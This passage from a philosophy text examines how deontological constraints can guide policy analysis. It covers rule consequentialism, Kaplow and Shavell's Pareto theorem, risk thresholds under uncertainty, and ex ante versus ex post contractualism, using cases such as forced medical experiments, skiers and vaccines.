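Brown calls the third condition dominance. Roughly, it requires a theory's verdicts in different choices to fit together so that one ranking could produce them all. A case from Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) shows how common-sense morality can violate this condition. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both of them, but either way you will lose the use of your arms. Because the sacrifice is so great, you may do nothing. But if you do make it, you must save both children, so saving only one is wrong. If you could reach only one child, however, you would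 be permitted either to save that child or to do nothing.

When you can save only one child, saving the child and doing nothing are both permissible, so a ranking would have to treat them as equally good. When you can save both children, doing nothing is permissible but saving only one is wrong, so the same ranking would have to place doing nothing above saving one, which contradicts the first case.

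A consequentializer could reply that saving one child when you could have saved two is a different outcome from saving the only child you could reach. That restores consistency, but if we may describe outcomes this finely, we can fit a ranking to almost any set of verdicts, and we learn nothing new from the ranking. An analyst would have to decide whether Programme B is permissible before knowing where to rank it.

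### Choosing rules by their results

Rule consequentialists judge rules, instead of acts, by their results. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics defines rule consequentialism as the view that an act is right if it is permitted by the rules whose acceptance by most of the community would tend to do the most good. In the best-known version, set out in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker asks which code would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it. He measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and counts the burden of teaching the code as well as the results of following it.

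Consider two rules about medical experiments. One forbids them without consent. The other lets officials force people to take part when they expect to save at least 50 people for each person killed. Suppose that over ten years, the permissive rule would lead to:

- five successful experiments like Programme B, saving a net 4,950 people
- three failed experiments, killing 30 people and saving nobody
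- 600 deaths a year among people who avoid hospitals because they fear being taken, or 6,000 in all

The permissive rule would cause a net loss of 1,080 lives, so a rule consequentialist would forbid all forced experiments, including the successful ones. This gives officials something close to a constraint without assigning any special value to the wrong of using people. Rule consequentialism is also a natural way to judge legislation, since legislators already choose rules.

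But the prohibition depends on the numbers. If fear of hospitals caused only 400 deaths a year, the permissive rule would save a net 920 lives, and forced experiments would be right. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris described a similar scheme for organs, in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors use each person's organs to save two or more patients. Whether rule consequentialism would permit such a lottery depends on how people would react to it. Most opponents would say the lottery wrongs the people it kills even if everyone else gets used to it.

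Another difficulty comes when breaking the best rule would do more good than following it. Suppose the stricter rule is in force and a minister can save a net 990 people by carrying out one experiment in complete secrecy, so that nobody avoids hospitals as a result. If the rule's only point is to save lives, it seems irrational to follow it here. J. J. C. Smart called this kind of obedience "rule worship". The minister could add an exception for secret experiments that save enough people, but if she adds an exception whenever breaking a rule would do more good, her rules will permit exactly what act consequentialism permits.

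Hooker has a good answer to the second half of this objection. A code with endless exceptions would be hard to teach, and people would trust one another less if they knew that everyone had internalised it. The best code therefore has fairly simple rules. Hooker answers the charge of irrationality by saying that a rule consequentialist need not begin with a commitment to doing the most good. One can accept the theory because it fits our considered moral judgements and explains what they have in common.

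This makes the view coherent, but the minister may still ask why she should let 990 people die to follow a rule meant to make people's lives go better. Hooker's code also includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do so. If 990 deaths are a disaster, the experiment may be permissible, and we again have to decide where to put the threshold.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

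Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, object to giving moral violations any weight beyond their effects on well-being. Under the Pareto principle, in the form they use, one policy is better than another if everyone is better off under it. This is perhaps the least controversial principle in welfare economics. Their theorem shows that the principle conflicts with a very wide range of moral views.

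Suppose a method of assessment, F, gives every possible state of the world a number, and higher numbers are better.

1. If F gives weight to anything besides well-being, there must be two states, x and y, in which each person is exactly as well off but F(x) is greater than F(y).
2. Choose some good that everyone wants more of, such as money. Start from y and give everyone a small additional amount of it. Call the result z.
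3. Everyone is better off in z than in y. Since everyone is as well off in y as in x, everyone is also better off in z than in x.
4. Assume that F is continuous in this good, so that a small enough change in how much people have makes only a small difference to F. We can then choose an amount so small that F(z) is still less than F(x).
5. F therefore ranks x above z, although everyone is better off in z.

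Suppose the same ten people die in each of the two health programmes, on the same day and without pain, and nobody ever learns how they died. Everyone's well-being is then the same in both. An analyst who ranks policies by total well-being but subtracts 100 units for each person killed in a forced experiment will place Programme B 1,000 units below Programme A. Now suppose Programme B gives each of the country's million citizens, including the ten, an additional 0.0005 units of well-being. This adds only 500 units to the total, so the analyst still prefers Programme A, even though every citizen would be better off under Programme B.

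A larger penalty makes the conflict worse, because the analyst would then reject even large benefits to everyone. The theorem allows a method that ranks policies by well-being first and uses other values only to break exact ties. This method is not continuous, since the smallest gain to everyone reverses its ranking. It is also little use to someone who believes in constraints, because exact ties almost never happen.

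The theorem applies directly to a goal rights system. It does not apply to Posner and Sunstein's prices, because those prices reflect moral violations only to the extent that the violations make people worse off. Avoiding the theorem is an advantage of pricing, but counting violations this way also makes the price of a secret experiment zero.

### Replies to the theorem

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang replied in 2003 that the theorem is valid but shows less than its title states. They accept it for a single society in which each person's preferences are fixed. But social choice theorists usually define welfarism more strictly, also requiring the same formula for turning individual well-being into a social ranking, whatever preferences people have. A method can violate that requirement and still satisfy the Pareto principle within each society.

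For example, a government might give double weight to the well-being of people who were born with a disability. The weights depend on something other than well-being, so two societies with the same levels of well-being could get different rankings. But the weights are fixed within each society, so a policy that makes everyone better off always increases the weighted total. Fleurbaey and colleagues say that ruling out such methods would require further assumptions, including that rankings are transitive and satisfy an independence condition.

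*Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle: Reply* (2004) grants the point but calls it irrelevant. Kaplow and Shavell were interested in principles such as making the punishment fit the crime, which are supposed to guide choices within a single society. They seem to be right, because a prohibition on forced experiments has to distinguish Programme A from Programme B in the same country with the same citizens, and fixed weights on people's well-being cannot do that.

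One could instead question the Pareto principle. Lewis Kornhauser argues in *The Non-Consequentialist Uses of Economic Analysis* that it conflicts with several other attractive ideas, including some that concern only well-being. Suppose social value is total well-being minus the sum of the squared differences between each person's well-being and the average. If all N people have a well-being of 1, the social value is N. If half of them have 2 and the other half have 12, the average is 7 and everyone is 5 away from it, so the social value is 7N − 25N, or −18N. The first society scores higher, although everyone is better off in the second. Kornhauser infers that we may have to choose between the Pareto principle and equality. I suspect most people would give up this measure of equality instead.

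Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) gives a more troubling example. A prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man may decide what he reads, then it is better for nobody to read the book than for the prude to read it, and better for the libertine to read it than for nobody to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the libertine, so by the Pareto principle that is better too. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others, and none is best.

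The usual liberal response is to let the libertine read the book and leave the prude alone. This gives up the Pareto principle for preferences, at least when they are about how others live. But the men's preferences may be a poor guide to their well-being, so the response does not show that we may leave people worse off. Kaplow and Shavell could insist on this distinction between preferences and well-being.

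A deontologist's best reply is that a constraint limits what people may do and does not rank outcomes. She can answer Chappell the same way. The theorem is about a function that assigns a value to every state of the world. The prohibition on forced experiments is not part of her ranking of outcomes, so that ranking can satisfy the Pareto principle and place the improved Programme B first.

This avoids the contradiction, but Kaplow and Shavell can point out that the government will still choose a policy that is worse for everyone. That would be hard to defend to the citizens. It matters whether the ten know that they would be better off and agree to take part. If they do, the experiment is no longer forced, and most deontologists would think the constraint mattered much less or not at all. If they refuse, the government would override their refusal for their own good as well as everyone else's.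 A deontologist who thinks people have authority over their own bodies will accept that respecting it sometimes leaves everyone slightly worse off.

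## Applying constraints when harm is only probable

In Programme B, the ministry knows that its experiment will kill people who never agreed to take part. Officials are seldom so certain that a policy will violate a constraint. A police chief who orders an arrest may be locking up an innocent man, and a minister who cancels a grant may be breaking her predecessor's promise. Almost every policy carries some risk of this kind, so officials cannot apply constraints without a rule about risk.

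### Three simple answers

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Huemer considers three rules an absolutist could adopt. Suppose acts of a certain kind are always wrong, and a policy has probability p of being such an act.

The strictest rule forbids the policy whenever p is above zero. But nearly everything we do has some chance of violating a constraint. For example, anything you do this afternoon might break a promise you have forgotten, so under this rule an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid you to do anything.

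The most lenient rule forbids the policy only when p is 1. The constraint would then almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. Even the researchers in Programme B could point to a tiny chance that all ten subjects would survive.

The third rule applies a constraint to a risky act only if the probability of violating the constraint is above a set level, called the risk threshold. (A stakes threshold is an amount of good, not a probability.) Good enough results can justify a policy below the risk threshold, but absolutists think no results can justify one above it. This fits ordinary judgements fairly well. For example, you may drive a friend to the airport despite a small risk of killing a pedestrian, but you may not drive along a crowded pavement to get there sooner.

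One complaint about risk thresholds is that they are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks why the highest acceptable risk should be 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. A defender can answer, as moderates do about stakes thresholds, that a boundary can be real without being sharp. A more serious complaint applies wherever the threshold lies.

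An absolutist might try to avoid thresholds by forbidding only intended harm, since a minister can know what she intends without knowing what will happen. Huemer replies that people can intend a harm and still be uncertain about its target. A judge who sends a man to prison intends to punish him but may not be certain that he is guilty.

### Two permissible acts that are wrong together

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the more serious complaint in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe you may kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but must never kill someone who threatens them innocently. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

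Suppose that the risk threshold is 10%, and that each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may then shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.92 × 0.92) = 0.1536

or about 15%. If you shoot both, you exceed the threshold, so it seems that you may perform each act but not the pair.

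If each shot is judged separately, the threshold permits both. But Jackson and Smith add that you could instead kill both skiers with one bullet. The threshold forbids that shot, because it has a 15% chance of killing an innocent person. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether you may kill both skiers.

One could instead say that the first shot uses up most of the risk you are allowed to take, so you may not take the second. This is not absurd for two skiers, but it gives terrible results when a government makes the same kind of decision thousands of times.

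### Why every court system exceeds the threshold

The absolutist philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Suppose that courts apply this constraint by convicting only when the chance of innocence is below 1%. Suppose also that in one year they convict 100,000 people, each with a 0.5% chance of being innocent. Every verdict meets the standard, but on average the courts will punish 500 innocent people, and they will almost certainly punish some.

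A stricter standard of proof helps less than one might expect. If the courts convicted 100,000 defendants, each with only a 0.01% chance of being innocent, they would still punish ten innocent people on average, and the chance that they punished none would be about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance of any wrongful conviction below 1%, they could convict people only when the chance of innocence was about 1 in 10 million. Evidence is hardly ever that good, so in practice the courts would have to close.

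Huemer also considers giving each juror an allowance of risk. With an allowance of 5%, a jury might convict a defendant who was 95% likely to be guilty. But jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need to be 99% sure this time. The standard of proof would then depend on who was on the jury, which is absurd. If the allowance covered all juries together, the standard would rise with each conviction.

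Anscombe could stress the word "knowingly", because no judge knows that the person in front of him is innocent. But the legislators who set up the courts know that some innocent people will go to prison, though they cannot know which ones.

### Does risk add up across victims?

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that constraints protect individuals. Each skier has a claim against you not to be killed if he is innocent, but the two skiers together do not make up a third person with another claim. The threshold therefore applies to the 8% risk to each skier separately, so you may shoot both. Similarly, a court system is permissible if no defendant faces too high a risk of undeserved punishment, even though someone is bound to suffer it.

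This is the most natural defence of criminal courts, and it explains why the number of other trials should not affect yours. But the problem remains when one person faces the same risk twice. If a man is tried for two unrelated crimes and has an 8% chance of being innocent of each, the risk of wronging him is below a 10% threshold for each conviction, but the chance that at least one conviction wrongs him is about 15%.

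The individualist view also has trouble with large numbers. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who can end it, and save many more lives than it costs, in either of two ways:

- He can shoot the brother of the enemy leader, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can let a computer choose at random one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile.

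A 10% threshold would rule out shooting the brother, which has a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent person, but allow destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has exactly a 10% chance of dying. The soldier would therefore have to kill a million innocent people for certain rather than risk killing one.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a case in which each individual's risk is tiny. If you drive to the shop for new running shoes, your car will release a virus that will spread around the world until it reaches and kills one person, whose identity nobody knows. It is harmless to everyone else. Each of the world's 7 billion people has a 1 in 7 billion chance of being the victim. That risk is far too low to make an ordinary car journey wrong, but you obviously may not drive to buy the shoes.

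The lottery version of Programme B seems to raise the same difficulty, since each citizen's risk is only 1 in 100,000. Here, though, an individualist has a good answer. After the draw, doctors must force ten particular people into the laboratory, and each of those ten then faces near-certain death. The driver with the virus never deals with an identified victim, so the answer is not available there. (Whether a citizen could reasonably accept such a small risk beforehand is a separate matter.)

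### Where could a threshold come from?

Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold from the principle, which almost everyone accepts, that one should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to give a result at least that good, and for some level it is more likely to do so. Suppose that one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket pays less if the coin lands heads, but it is just as likely to pay at least $1 and more likely to pay at least $2, so it stochastically dominates the first. It is hard to see why anyone would choose the first ticket.

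In Tarsney's main example, you have a ticket to a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, and you can't reach her to ask. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. An absolutist about promises ranks keeping one above any pleasure and breaking one below any displeasure. The table shows how likely each choice is to turn out at least as well as each of these outcomes.

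| A result at least as good as | Painting, if a promise is 50% likely | Game, if a promise is 50% likely | Painting, if a promise is 49% likely | Game, if a promise is 49% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting without having promised (5) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| The game without having promised (20) | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

When the probability of a promise is 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so you ought to paint. At 49%, the game is slightly more likely to give a result worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. This comparison sets the risk threshold in this case at exactly 50%, so nobody has to choose a figure. Uncertainty about other things can lower the threshold. On Tarsney's figures, it drops to 40% if your team might lose and spoil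 the afternoon.

This is an ingenious answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the threshold is far too high for serious constraints. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not ignore the constraint against punishing the innocent merely because the chance of innocence is 49%. He therefore treats the 50% threshold as a minimum, to which deontologists can add stricter principles. They would still need another argument to establish how high a chance of innocence, between 0% and 50%, a court's standard of proof should allow.

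The derivation also depends on ranking promise-keeping above every ordinary good. If painting had only its ordinary value of 5 whether or not you had promised, it could not stochastically dominate the game unless the promise was certain. But many constraints, such as the one against killing, are more naturally limits than achievements, since you don't do something wonderful by not killing anyone.

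Tarsney replies to Jackson and Smith that deontologists should judge each choice separately and treat a combination of permissible choices as permissible. Killing both skiers with one bullet still involves two choices, because you could have spared either of them. If you could only shoot both or neither, you would have one choice with a 15% risk, and the threshold would forbid it. So you may kill both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. The reply also makes criminal courts hard to justify, because a parliament voting on whether to have them cannot decide each future verdict. It therefore seems to face a single choice that is certain to lead to the punishment of innocent people.

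Tarsney argues that an absolutist has to accept something equally strange, using a series of small steps:

1. One person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people.
2. If so, a thousand people may each do this separately, with different potential victims and different groups to save.
3. If they may, one person may do it a thousand times during her life.
4. She may then do it a thousand times at once, even by pressing a single button.
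5. She may still press the button if she has no way of deciding the thousand cases individually.
6. She may press it even if she knows that exactly ten innocent people will die.
7. She may press it even if she knows their names.

The conclusion is that one may kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. Tarsney thinks the least bad step to reject is the fifth, which combines many choices into one. The sixth is hard to reject because by then the chance that nobody innocent will die is only about 0.004%.

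### Changing how much good can count

Another approach uses expected value but limits how much good results can count. Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that an absolutist needs a change of this kind. A theory that judges a risky act only by that act's possible outcomes and their probabilities, and that allows some risks but forbids others, cannot always treat morally equivalent acts alike. Lee-Stronach describes two ways to avoid this result by comparing an act with its alternatives.

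The first ranks acts by how well they respect constraints, and considers good results only to break ties. This rule would stop an ambulance service from driving its ambulances if doing so raised the chance of killing a pedestrian even slightly, assuming that rescuing patients counts only as a good result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lee-Stronach had earlier combined such a ranking with a rule for ignoring small probabilities, which would allow the service to drive them.

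The second, which Lee-Stronach developed with Seth Lazar in 2019, puts a ceiling on the value of good results. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units in total, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But a 5% risk of killing one counts as a loss of only 50 units, so saving enough people can justify it. The risk threshold is therefore 10%, and it would be lower for a graver constraint, whose violation would count as a greater loss.

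To explain why one patient's life should matter less because a policy also saves many others, Lee-Stronach argues that the moral value of doing good can depend on how one does it. If officials torture a child to make everyone else happy, the happiness may do little or nothing to justify the torture. This argument is plausible when the good comes from wrongdoing, but much less so when most of the good would have happened without it.

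Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, illustrates this with Gary, who runs a charity and will save 5 million lives by going to work. Driving one of his cars would save one more life on the way but cost $1 extra. Because Gary's work already brings the total close to the ceiling, saving one more life adds almost nothing, and on Barrington's figures it is worth less than the dollar. A health ministry that already saves many people would likewise have almost no reason to save another.

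The ceiling doesn't make the courts permissible either. If each wrongful conviction counts for 1,000 units against the courts and they make 500 of them, the total is 500,000, while the benefits of criminal justice cannot exceed 100. One could apply a separate ceiling to each verdict, but then every verdict might be permissible while the system as a whole was not, which was the original problem.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

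Many risk assessors in medicine and public health ignore *de minimis* risks, meaning dangers whose probability is below some very small threshold. Barrington shows that the result of ignoring these risks can depend on how one describes the outcomes.

Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a new missile. Both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 probability of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people inside or one with 101.

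| | Outcome if the missile goes astray | Probability | Does the commander ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | 100 deaths | 0.004 | No |
| Doris | 99 deaths | 0.002 | Yes |
| Doris | 101 deaths | 0.002 | Yes |

Boris may not test his missile, but Doris may test hers, even though both tests carry the same risk of disaster and each would kill 0.4 people on average. If Doris divided the possible outcomes finely enough, she could ignore any risk, however large. Similarly, an analyst could ignore a vaccine's side effects by listing each age group separately.

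The rule can avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the ways an act could violate the constraint, then comparing the total with the threshold. Doris's total is also 0.004, so the rule would forbid both tests. The example therefore counts against ignoring improbable outcomes, but not against limiting an act's total risk.

Someone who ignores small risks also can't compare them. In another of Barrington's cases, a doctor ignores risks below 1 in 500,000. The ordinary vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Mixing in a chemical turns it pink and raises the chance to 1 in a million. Because the doctor ignores both risks, she has no reason to prefer the ordinary vaccine, even though the pink one is a hundred times more likely to kill the patient.

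### Removing acts that are too risky

Barrington proposes a two-stage rule called Filtered Maximization. The agent first gives each kind of violation a negative "duty value" and calculates the expected duty value of every available act. She removes any act whose expected duty value is too low, however much good it would do. She then chooses the remaining act with the highest overall expected value, still counting each act's small risk of violation.

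In Barrington's example, killing a person has a duty value of −10 million, breaking a promise has a duty value of −10,000, and the filter removes anything below −1,000. An act that might kill one person passes only if the probability is no more than 1 in 10,000. If it might kill two people, the limit is 1 in 20,000. A car trip with a 1 in a million chance of killing someone has an expected duty value of −10, so it passes, and the driver may take it if it is worth more than 10.

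This rule improves on ignoring small risks. Neither vaccine exceeds the doctor's limit, but in the second stage she will choose the ordinary one because it is safer. The rule also resembles the simple method of striking out forbidden policies before ranking the rest, except that the analyst strikes out policies that are too likely to be forbidden. It still needs a supplement for cases where the filter removes every option.

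Barrington acknowledges that the filter has some odd results. Suppose you point a gun at a woman, and 99 of its 100 chambers are loaded. The filter forbids you to fire, however much good it would do. But suppose you first toss 14 coins and fire only if they all land heads. The chance that you kill her is then about 1 in 16,500, which is within the limit, so a large enough benefit could make this plan permissible. A defender might say that once all the coins have landed heads, firing is a new act, and the filter forbids it. This reply works if you pull the trigger yourself, but not if you have set up a machine to toss the coins and fire the gun.

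Barrington finds this result hard to justify, but thinks that any absolutist who allows small risks will struggle to avoid it. A minister could use the same trick with Programme B by having a computer start the experiment with a probability of one in a million.

Filtered Maximization does not solve Jackson and Smith's problem. If the filter allows at most 0.01 expected wrongful convictions per act, a verdict with a 0.5% chance of error passes, but the court system as a whole, with 500 expected wrongful convictions, fails. The theory does not settle whether the analyst should apply the filter to each verdict or to the whole system.

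### Multiplying a constraint's weight by its probability

Moderate deontologists have a simpler solution. If a certain violation counts against an act with weight W, then a probability p of violation counts against it with weight p × W. Huemer recommends this rule, which forbids an act unless

b > p × W

where b is the expected good that the act would do.

Suppose that killing an innocent skier counts as much as losing 100 lives, and that shooting each of two skiers would save ten people. If each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, shooting one carries an expected loss equivalent to 8 lives and saves ten, so you may shoot. Shooting both carries an expected loss of 16 and saves 20, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. If the chance of innocence were 12%, the expected loss would be 12 for one skier and 24 for both, and you could shoot neither. When each act is permissible on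 its own, the combination is also permissible, because the benefits and the expected losses add up. This holds even if the risks are not independent, as long as one act does not change the effects of the other.

The same reasoning gives a standard of proof. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and p is the chance that the defendant is innocent, a court should convict when 10p is less than 1 − p, or when p is below about 9%. A limit of 1% assumes that punishing an innocent person is 99 times as bad. If every conviction meets the chosen standard, the system as a whole meets it too. With a 0.5% chance of innocence in each of 100,000 convictions, the courts punish about 500 innocent people and 99,500 guilty ones. That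 is 199 guilty people for each innocent one, more than the 99 that even the 1% limit requires.

A moderate can also deal with Tarsney's series of steps. If it takes 2,000 lives to justify one killing, a 1% risk of killing counts as much as 20 lives, so she rejects the first step, which saves only ten. If it takes 500, the risk counts as five lives, and she accepts every step, including the conclusion. In neither case does she have to distinguish one button from a thousand. (This works only if the stakes threshold is a simple multiple of the harm, not a fixed amount.)

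An absolutist cannot use the formula, because any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite weight is infinite, so the rule again forbids everything. Huemer thinks this is a good reason to be a moderate. Tarsney objects that moderates who reason this way give up most of what is distinctive about deontology. But these moderates can still make W very large and refuse to kill one person to prevent five murders by others.

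### What the multiplication leaves out

Before applying the formula, the analyst must decide which acts count as violations and how grave they are, since the probabilities do not determine either. If each of the ten deaths in Programme A had a weight of 2,000 lives, together they would outweigh the 1,000 lives the vaccine saves by 20 to 1, and the ministry could not use it. The ministry could use the vaccine only if each death had a weight of less than 100 lives. A moderate who accepts the vaccine must therefore treat a death from a side effect as a much less serious violation than a killing in a forced experiment, or as no violation at all.

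Tenenbaum thinks that this kind of judgement should come first. He holds that deontological rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and that a change in risk matters because it can turn one kind of act into another. One rule might forbid killing, another might allow us to endanger people only for a very significant good, and a third might let us impose trivial risks for small benefits. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a man might be safer if Tenenbaum fired at him from ten metres away than if Tenenbaum drove him home. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering the man. One could give the two acts different weights to match this judgement, but the weights would then depend on the judgement.

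The multiplication also assigns the same value to a risky act that happens to harm no one as to an act that was safe all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a deontologist may think a person who recklessly endangers someone has wronged her even if no harm results. If a ministry sends workers into a mine without checking the air, the workers have a complaint against it even if they all come out healthy.

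Knowledge also matters on Tenenbaum's account. If you must not serve meat to vegetarians and you don't know whether your guest is one, you should ask her rather than estimate the probability. An official who suspects that people are sleeping in a disused factory must have someone look inside before she demolishes it. Someone who weighs harms by their probability could reply that looking has a high expected value because it takes little effort. This is usually true, but Tenenbaum's explanation seems closer to how a conscientious official would think.

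It is less clear what Tenenbaum's view requires when nobody can find out whether someone is an aggressor. He thinks that you may shoot the two skiers if you know that each is an aggressor, and that you must not shoot either if you don't know this. His view doesn't add up the probabilities of error across the two shots, so Jackson and Smith's argument does not apply directly. But he recognizes that a similar problem arises in a long war. A soldier may know, each time he fires, that his target is a combatant, and also know that over the years he will probably make a mistake.

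He accepts what Huemer finds paradoxical, that a series of acts can be wrong even though each act would be permissible on its own. Suppose you take your dog to an office where one unknown colleague has a severe allergy, and the dog could harm her only if the three of you were stuck in a lift. An occasional ride is fine. But if you become the lift operator and bring the dog every day, you are doing something different, because she will probably have a serious reaction sooner or later. The multiplication cannot capture this if the risks are independent, because when the benefit of one ride outweighs its risk, a thousand rides must be permissible too.

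This warning is useful to policy analysts because agencies often approve small risks one at a time and may never consider the whole series. Sometimes the series is no different from a single risky act. Firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is as bad as firing one such revolver with four bullets, because the chance of hitting her is about two in three either way. But Tenenbaum thinks that setting up a criminal justice system is an essentially different act from conducting a trial, so different prohibitions can apply to it. He gives no general test for telling the two kinds of case apart, and without one an analyst will often have to rely on expected numbers.

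His account does explain why a state owes something to the people it wrongly convicts, which the numbers alone do not. If your dog harms your colleague on a single visit, you can honestly tell her that it was a tragic coincidence, but the lift operator cannot honestly say this. A state that convicts 100,000 people a year also cannot tell an innocent prisoner that his case was bad luck nobody could have expected, because it knew that there would be prisoners like him. It therefore owes them appeals that can discover the mistake, and compensation when they do.

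## Comparing small risks to many with large losses to few

An analyst who multiplies each harm by its probability treats a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a million people as equal to one certain death, because the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1. But different patterns of risk can give the same expected number of deaths.

| Situation | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
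|---|---|---|
| One named person will die | 100% | 1 |
| One person in a million will die, but nobody knows who | 100% | 1 |
| Each of a million people has a separate one-in-a-million risk | About 63% | 1 |
| There is a one-in-a-million chance that all million people will die | 0.0001% | 1 |

If only expected deaths matter, these situations are equally bad. Contractualists, who ask whether we can justify a policy to each person, may disagree.

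### Scanlon's test

T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, explains two limits on reasonable objections. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, not because it lowers total well-being. We must also compare objections one at a time, so a thousand people with small objections cannot combine them into a large one. We should then choose the policy whose strongest individual objection is weakest.

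In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped under live transmission wires during a World Cup match. Unless we interrupt the broadcast for 20 minutes, he will be in severe pain for an hour, though he will have no lasting injury. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

Yet Scanlon would allow a company that takes adequate precautions to build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though accidents will probably hurt some workers as badly as Jones. Whether his test permits this depends on what people may appeal to when they object. An ex ante justification appeals to each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and an ex post justification appeals to what actually happens to people.

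Ex ante and ex post objections can differ greatly. In Curran's example, exactly one of a million people will die of a disease, and nobody can find out who. A pill would remove the danger but make everyone nauseous, and each person would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of death than feel sick. Ex ante, everyone objects to the pill. Ex post, one person objects to dying without it, and nobody who takes it can complain of anything worse than nausea.

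### Frick's three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a separate 0.1% chance of dying.
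- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but cannot save the other 1,000, and we know who they are.

Frick begins with a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Suppose life in full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Her expected well-being is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with Vaccine 2, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. Even if Ann dies, we can tell her parents that we did what was best for her, given what we knew.

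Vaccine 3 also gives an average of 9.99, but we could not say this to the parents of the 1,000 children it cannot save. Each of those children would lose 8 if we chose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1, while no other child would lose more than 2 if we chose Vaccine 1.

| Method | Ranking of the vaccines |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 2 and 3 tie, ahead of 1 |
| Ex ante contractualism | 2, then 1, then 3 |
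| Ex post contractualism | 1, ahead of 2 and 3, which roughly tie |

Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 3 only on the ex ante view. Most people would probably agree that abandoning 1,000 known children is worse than giving all the children the same small risk. Rüger reports that Scanlon originally took the ex post view but has since changed his position and credited Frick.

### The reply that someone will certainly die

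With Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and the chance that none will is practically zero. An ex post contractualist can therefore say that some child will die and that her objection to this is much stronger than an objection to a paralysed leg. On this view, not knowing in advance which child will die does little to weaken her objection.

Rüger develops this reply with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass, which is weaker than the glass of the other 25. A villain makes you choose whether he shoots at the weak box, which would kill the hostage inside, or at the 25 stronger boxes, which would disfigure those hostages and reduce the well-being of each from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected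 well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view implies that you should now let him kill the person in the weak box.

Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should matter, since if you could see inside, you would spare the person in the weak box, whoever it was. Frick could answer that Zeta, not knowing which box she is in, would ask you to choose the single shot. This is a good answer, because it would be strange to refuse a request that all 26 hostages had reason to make.

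But the hostages would also have reason to ask you not to look inside. If you looked, Frick's view would require you to spare the person in the weak box, which would lower everyone's expected well-being to 9.52. Frick permits a vaccine when only a very expensive test could identify the children it will fail. It would be harder to defend a ministry that refused to run a cheap test because everyone's prospects were better without it.

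### Identified and statistical lives

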